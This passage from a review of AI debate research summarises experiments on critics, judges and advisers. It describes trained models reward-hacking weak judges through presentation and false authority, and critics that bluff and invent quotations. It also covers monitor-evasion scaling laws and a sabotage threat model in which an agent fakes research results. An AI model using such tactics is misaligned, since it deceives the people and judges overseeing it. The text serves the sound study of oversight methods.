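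The experiments used 28 questions from programming, formal mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When the proposer selected programs without facing a critic, the judge approved more of them, but fewer were correct. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the drop in correctness on programming and reduced it on proofs. Letting the critic pick its best critique instead of using its first made no measurable difference. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

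If the result about critics also holds in training, designers could use a fixed critic instead of self-play. Arcadia Alignment did not claim this. Some questions left little room for improvement once a critic was present, and the estimates became noisier as the critic's selection became stronger. Selecting drafts can also miss behaviour that is rare at the start. A trick that appears in one draft out of a thousand has a 5% chance of appearing among fifty, while training can sample it once, reward it and make it common. Selecting drafts also treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others.

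### A critic that hacked the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a proposer and a critic together on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to make harsh objections without substance, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

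A proposer can improve under such a judge as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts only 20% of right solutions but 5% of wrong ones. A right solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward, so a method that compares several attempts at the same problem can still teach the proposer to solve it. But if the critic keeps improving until the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often, the proposer has nothing to learn from.

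Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of these problems at the start. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with so few tokens for checking a solution may be able to bluff more easily.

The rules also encouraged bluffing. The critic won only if the judge rejected the solution, so when the solution was right, an honest critic was sure to do badly and a dishonest one had a chance. In the 2018 game, the second debater could give the same answer as the first. So the experiment shows that training can produce a dishonest critic, but not that it would do so under the 2018 rules.

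### Fewer lies past the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

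The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob, a standard method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They also trained her with a program that checked her final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit for the other two methods.

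| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the gain from using true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because the true-answer figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain of 2.11 points would be about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also stayed close to its peak for longer, which gave it more chances to get a high reading by luck.

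The results after accuracy peaked matter more. When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. Researchers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for questions where nobody would know when accuracy had peaked.

To see whether Alice was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose Alice hands in 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. (The numbers in this example are made up.)

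| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The coefficient multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and scales the result. Early in training, this gives

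(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 28 × 70 × 30) ≈ 0.61.

Alice doesn't solve more problems later on, but her reward rises by 0.20 and the correlation falls by half. Accuracy falls much less, because it overstates the skill of a judge who accepts nearly everything.

In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily when Alice trained without Bob and stayed level for much longer when she trained with him. Without him, she learned to sway the judge through presentation and false authority. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop the same habits, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

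Other explanations for the result are less convincing. Some forms of extra help for the judge did not work. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in numbered steps lowered her accuracy. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train along with Alice was no better than no critic. That contradicts what Arcadia Alignment found by selecting drafts, although Kenton and colleagues give few details. The results may differ because training gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

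Another of their experiments suggests that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When given only a fifth of the training problems, a model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while a model that learned from the judge lost less of its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that mathematical skill is often specific to a problem, while a model may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every problem.

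Longer debates also helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and keeping its replies under 50 words. Without Bob, Alice quickly learned to fool this judge. Bob's critique slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting Alice reply slowed it further, bringing her accuracy almost up to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. This is one of the few results in which an extra turn made a clear difference, as one would expect from the 2018 argument when the judge can't solve the problem alone. In the transcripts, however, Bob mostly bluffed, even inventing quotations, and Alice answered with more forceful rhetoric.

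The normal judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the right answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspected that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. A critic may therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, much as honest debaters did in the logic debates of 2024.

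### The 150-word limit

These results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three kept the game balanced. They concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless designers restrict the players.

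One can defend the word limit as an auxiliary assumption that was there from the start. The 2018 game has debaters make short statements up to a limit, and Irving and colleagues suggested that a statement could be any sentence of moderate length. A 150-word critique is closer to their proposal than an unlimited one. Khan and colleagues had also already needed word limits for the same reason. On this view, the runs without a limit tested debate with a judge that was already known to be unsuitable.

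The limit was still a repair, since Kenton and colleagues added it after seeing the game fail. But it leads to new predictions, as Lakatos's standard requires. A judge with no preference for length should not need a limit, and designers should be able to relax the limit as judges improve. Nobody has reported testing either prediction. The three limits gave similar peak accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one particular limit. At 150 words, however, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated again, which suggests that the limit can't safely go much higher. A limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake that takes more than 150 words to describe.

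Bob's behaviour within the limit is the stronger evidence against the 2018 hopes. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to treat misleading the judge as a failure. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did and instead quibbled about the wording of problems. He behaved the same way under a second set of instructions, which were to argue against Alice, so the reward had overridden the request for honesty.

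This counts against the prediction that both debaters try to tell the truth at equilibrium, though it would be weaker evidence if they had not reached one. Kenton and colleagues checked how far the game had settled by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob showed no clear improvement after about 25% of training, and Alice showed none after about 40%. Neither showed signs of repeatedly forgetting and relearning how to win. That is modest evidence for the separate hope that self-play can be stable, although comparing only nearby versions could miss a slow cycle.

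The better defence is again that the rules rewarded the critic only for attacking. So the experiment refutes the idea that competition alone makes every player honest, but it leaves open whether two debaters who can agree would both be honest. It supports the narrower claim that training against a restricted critic can improve the proposer's answers even when the critic is not honest. That may be enough in practice, since users would see only the answers. The word limit is then an acceptable rule, if designers can find the right limit for each new judge.

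### What mathematics leaves out

The right limit is easier to find in mathematics because researchers can look up the answers. When a critic wins on almost every problem, they can see that many of the rejected solutions were right. If a critic of transit plans won almost every time, nobody could easily tell whether it was fooling the judge or the plans were bad. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice under the judge without using true answers, but they needed those answers to find Alice's peak, measure reward hacking and compare methods.

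Mathematics also makes answers easier for the judge to check. Careful solvers will usually reach the same number, so the judge can redo part of the calculation. A judge deciding whether thirty years of lower fares justify two years of noise has no calculation to redo. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a flattering or confident argument may then be much harder to distinguish from a sound one.

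The task may have been harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, regardless of her reasoning. Exposing a bad step did not settle the dispute, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. Debate could have a larger advantage if the judge ruled on the reasoning instead. The judge would then also catch right answers that rest on bad arguments, which the accuracy figures count as successes.

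The gap in ability between judge and debater was also small. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems, and Alice at her best solved three quarters. Both came from the same model family and probably shared some blind spots. A person supervising a far more capable system would face a different kind of gap, although Kenton and colleagues note that developers might use each generation of models to judge the next.

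A model can get better at mathematics without becoming more honest. Alice had no reason to prefer a wrong answer unless it was easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues tried to give her one by instructing her to answer incorrectly. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. But this also happened without Bob, so it isn't evidence for debate in particular. They called it a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned. A model with the learned goal of getting a particular transit plan built might solve every problem in the training set and still mislead its judge about the plan.

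A better test would move the debaters and judge to a new subject. In 2023, Radhakrishnan proposed training both on subjects with known answers, then freezing the judge and training the debaters by self-play on a new subject. The experimenters would know the answers in the new subject but keep them out of the training. They would also have to fix the word limit and the other rules before changing subjects. If a critic soon learns to bluff the judge when trained on contract law but not when trained on mathematics, the word limit worked because it suited mathematics.

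## What separates the positive results from the null ones

Debate experiments differ in many design choices besides the word limit on critics, so when one finds a benefit and another does not, there are usually several possible reasons. The table compares the main experiments that measured accuracy in debates held in words. "Assigned adviser" means ordinary consultancy, "free adviser" means open consultancy, and "points" means percentage points of accuracy.

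| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | What judges could not see | Comparison | Sides | Outcome for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both 2022 studies | Freelance writers | People | Nothing, but time was short | No arguments | Assigned | No benefit |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People; GPT-4 | People | The story | Assigned adviser | Assigned | 10 points better with people, no benefit with GPT-4 |
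| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models | People; models | The story | No help; assigned adviser | Assigned | Better than both |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, hidden text | Model | Models | The text | Judge alone; assigned adviser | Assigned | Better than both, except with the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, no hidden text | Model | Models | Nothing | Judge alone; assigned adviser | Assigned | Better than the adviser, mixed against the judge alone |
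| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Trained model | Model | The story | One or two assigned advisers | Assigned | 9 points better than one adviser |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Model | People; models | Sources the debaters did not cite | Assigned adviser | Assigned | 10 points better with people |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Model | People; models | No set text | First answer; assigned adviser | Assigned | People improved, models mixed |
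| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Weaker models | Nothing | Answer alone; free adviser | Chosen | Better than the adviser in 3 of the first 5 pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Models | Nothing | Two separate advisers | Each model's own answer | 8 points worse |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Models in training | Weaker model | Nothing | Training without a critic | Solver chose, critic had to attack | Solver 2 points better |

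### Hidden evidence

Results up to 2024 depended largely on whether the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. Debate helped judges who could not read the story being debated, but not those who could. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the same debaters helped judges more when the text was hidden from them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, concluded that the gains had not yet carried over to set-ups where debaters and judges had the same or nearly the same information.

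Two results from 2026 don't fit this pattern. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the whole program or puzzle, and a critic still helped in some pairings. In the training experiment, a critic improved a solver's mathematics even though the judge could see everything. The study by Carro and colleagues is less clearly an exception. Its debaters had no private text, but a participant who had never heard of Concorde could learn about it from them. That participant was in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story, except that there was no program to check the quotations.

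Hiding the story did not produce a benefit when GPT-4 debated before human judges in 2023, but this is weak evidence. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 12 points, so GPT-4's debates could have been nearly as useful as those between people.

### The gap in skill

Whether debate helps may also depend on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. This would explain why in 2024 a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after debates than alone, and why in 2026 critics no better than the judge at checking solutions didn't help.

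But a wider gap in ability between debaters and judges does not reliably bring a larger benefit. Carro and colleagues considered the gap largest when the judges were people or small open models, and smallest when they were proprietary models. People improved after debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B became much less accurate, and GPT-5.2 improved even though it was closer to the debaters in ability. Among the code pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested first, the one with the widest gap in problem-solving ability gained nothing.

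These studies also measured skill differently. Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards, while Elasky and colleagues measured how well each model told right solutions from wrong ones. Very weak judges may be unable to use the arguments they hear, so a moderate gap in skill could be best. But that idea can explain any result unless researchers define "moderate" in advance.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues tried to predict what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between a supervisor and a system trying to evade it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They then used the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters to calculate the supervisor's chance of winning from the difference between its supervisor rating and its opponent's evasion rating.

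They assumed that a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability *g* in three stages:

- Below a threshold *g*₁, the model can't play and its rating stays at *E*₁.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, the rating rises in a straight line, *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁).
- Above *g*₂, the model has nothing left to learn and its rating stays at *E*₂.

In debate, the judge is the supervisor and both debaters count as evaders, although one of them is honest. A more capable model improves both debaters, so Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat, and it did. The judge's rating rose with general ability on three of four question sets, each with only 20 questions.

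They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. As a made-up example, suppose the first supervisor has even odds against a system 400 points above it in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one rating point in either role.

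| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps are safer, but every extra step is another chance to fail, so two steps are best here.

For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for a game of hidden identities, a search for backdoors in code, and a simulated escape. Debate's lead means little, because a judge can win half of all debates by tossing a coin, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate stays near 50% as the gap grows further, and it is an extrapolation, since the models tested spanned only about 270 points of general ability. The study did not test judges without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped them.

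### Is the usual comparison too weak?

Many of the favourable results compare debate with an adviser that is told which answer to defend. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that researchers should compare debate with a stronger baseline, because half of these advisers have to argue for a falsehood. He proposed training an adviser to pick the answer it can defend most convincingly, and then using that answer.

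Let *c*_c and *c*_i be how convincing the best arguments are for the correct and incorrect answers. If *c*_c > *c*_i, even a scheming adviser gets the most reward by defending the correct answer, so the user gets the right answer. If *c*_i > *c*_c, a free adviser can be wrong every time, whereas a judge who believes every assigned adviser is still right half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew they were in this situation should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

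He also argued that a free adviser could beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the correct answer is on average 2 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, but the judge's reaction to each argument varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Debate would then pick the correct answer only about 53% of the time. A free adviser who can't predict this variation does best by always defending the correct answer.

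A commenter who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied that a model trained by debate would also learn to choose the most defensible answer. The fair comparison is therefore between advisers and debaters who are both free to choose their answers, and Roger agreed that debate would share this benefit. The commenter defended the even split as a way to measure how much information a method gives the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can be right just as often by always agreeing with it, without supervising it.

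Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that a judge who hears only one side may be unable to tell truth from lies. He said he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one alone but would have to choose between them in a debate. On this view, the assigned adviser is a reasonable model of a deceptive AI, which will defend a falsehood when it has something to gain.

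The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues provides some evidence on this dispute. Judges ended up with the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Correct answers were therefore more convincing on average, but this depended on what the judge had believed beforehand.

| Judge's first answer | Accepted the adviser's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
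|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 51% |
| Wrong | 75% | 81% |

An adviser that knew the judge's first answer would therefore do best by agreeing with it. It would then be right only as often as the judges' first answers, 61% of the time, while judges were right 70% of the time after debates. The difference between 75% and 81% could be due to chance, but it illustrates how an adviser trained to convince people might learn to flatter them.

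The weak baseline explains why debate could beat consultancy on every type of task in 2024 without always beating a judge working alone. It doesn't explain the gains that Elasky and colleagues found over a free adviser, or that Khan and colleagues found over unaided judges. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with training a solver under a judge without a critic, which is close to Roger's proposal, and debate did slightly better.

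### Measuring what the adviser gains

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing methods. It describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer the adviser picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics, so OpenTrust would score very well even though nobody is supervising the model.

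They proposed measuring how much better an adviser does by telling the truth, which they called the agent score difference:

log *p*_T − log *p*_F.

Here *p*_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and *p*_F is the corresponding probability for the false answer. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0. If we treat the verdicts in the COVID-19 study as probabilities, consultancy scores log 0.84 − log 0.63 ≈ 0.29 and debate scores log 0.70 − log 0.30 ≈ 0.85.

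When identical models debate and speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is being scored, so *p*_T and *p*_F add up to one and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge. This equivalence doesn't hold for consultancy, where accuracy also depends on how often the adviser lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that the methods of earlier debate experiments don't carry over to other forms of oversight.

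They tried the measure on 100 mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Some advisers had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer without help, and lower than showing it one argument without letting it ask questions, so talking to the adviser may have made this judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, and the models lied only because their instructions told them to. An average can also hide the questions on which lying is the better strategy, as it was with judges who began with a wrong answer about COVID-19.

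### Length and questions

Later results are evidence against two explanations that seemed plausible in 2023 for the first success with human judges, namely longer debates and questions from the judge. Khan et al., Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. all found that judges did about as well with only the opening arguments. Letting people question the debaters made no difference in the 2024 study of persuasive models, and letting model judges ask questions had no significant effect in preliminary runs by Elasky et al.

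The clearest exception is the 2026 training experiment, where a reply from the solver helped when the judge could not reason privately. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, among those who found no effect from extra turns, suggested that their questions may have been too simple to need them.

### People and models as judges

All four studies with human judges since 2023 found some benefit from debate, while results with model judges vary by model. Michael said in 2024 that models were not very good at judging or debating. He expected debate to need as much human feedback as companies already use to train their models.

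But the people in those four studies all lacked facts that the debaters could supply. There appear to be no published accuracy figures for people judging debates about code or logic when they can see all the material. OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, which the judges could read in full, were unreliable. The apparent advantage of human judges may therefore be due to evidence being hidden from them. Carro and colleagues showed people and models the same debates, but many of the larger models already knew most of the answers.

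Most of the results fit the explanation that debate helps when the debaters can supply something the judge lacks and the judge can check it. Verified quotations from a story the judge can't see meet this condition, as do inputs that make a program fail. In the 2024 logic debates, the honest debaters often named the right flaw, but the judge could not recognize it. However, this explanation was based on these same results, so they don't test it.

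A proper test would vary these factors separately. Combining hidden or visible text, human or model judges, and four comparisons (judge alone, one adviser, two separate advisers, and debate) would give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions. Reliably telling 75% accuracy from 80% takes about 1,100 verdicts in each condition, assuming the verdicts are independent, whereas Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates.

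### What a safety case would need

Even if researchers knew exactly when debate helps judges, they would still need to show that it makes a system safe. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for trusting a system in one particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. The danger they considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

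"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" argues that debate training has brought the agent close to the best possible play, that an agent playing this well is nearly always correct, that continued training keeps its error rate low in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. These four claims depend on further premises, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
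|---|---|
| Good play is possible with realistic computing power | Partial proof for prover-estimator debate; no proof that a model can learn it |
| Training settles near the best play | Partly tested in mathematics in 2026 |
| Models don't avoid strategies they don't want training to reinforce | Not tested |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Proof under assumptions; the first attempt at training taught the models little |
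| Small errors in the steps seldom change the answer | Not tested on realistic questions |
| People can reach true answers through step-by-step arguments | Weak evidence from Ought's argument trees |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Partly tested; judges were often overconfident |
| A model can stand in for human judges | Partly tested; GPT-4o agreed with people on about two thirds of COVID-19 verdicts |
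| Continued training keeps errors rare in use | Not tested |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Not tested |

Buhl and colleagues separated two ways in which debate can fail. They imagined a process, *M*, that uses an enormous amount of computation to follow every possible argument and have a simulated human judge each one. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answer as *M* with much less computation, and *M* is supposed to be right. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether a wrong verdict in an experiment came from the debaters following the wrong argument, or whether people would have judged wrongly even after seeing every argument.

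The tolerable error rate depends on how many bad actions an agent would need to carry out sabotage. Suppose it needs ten and performs 1,000 actions in a run. If 0.1% of actions are bad, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If 1% are bad, the chance is 54%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a scheming agent could save its bad actions for a single run.

No debate experiment has shown error rates this low on hard questions. At its best, the solver trained in 2026 got about a quarter of its problems wrong. Most of these mistakes were probably failures of ability, but they would still count, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They say their own argument "is not strong with current techniques".

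### Predictions made in advance

None of the studies in the table appears to have registered its predictions before collecting data. Registration would be especially useful here because researchers have many comparisons to choose from. They could compare debate with a judge alone, an assigned adviser, a free adviser or two separate advisers, and score each comparison by accuracy, macro-F1 or agent score difference. If debate had no effect and these 12 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result with *p* < 0.05 would be 46%.

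The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Some researchers have taken other precautions. Khan and colleagues reported all seven of their preliminary experiments with people, and Elasky and colleagues corrected for multiple tests within each group of comparisons.

Roger came closest to registering a prediction. In *Open consultancy*, he gave a 70% probability that a free adviser, trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both an assigned adviser and debate on QuALITY. He gave a 50% probability that an adviser that reasons before choosing an answer would also beat both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kenton and colleagues later tested free advisers without training them. Roger commented that their results did not show whether an adviser trained to be convincing would still do best by defending what it believes. Nobody appears to have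 run the experiments he described.
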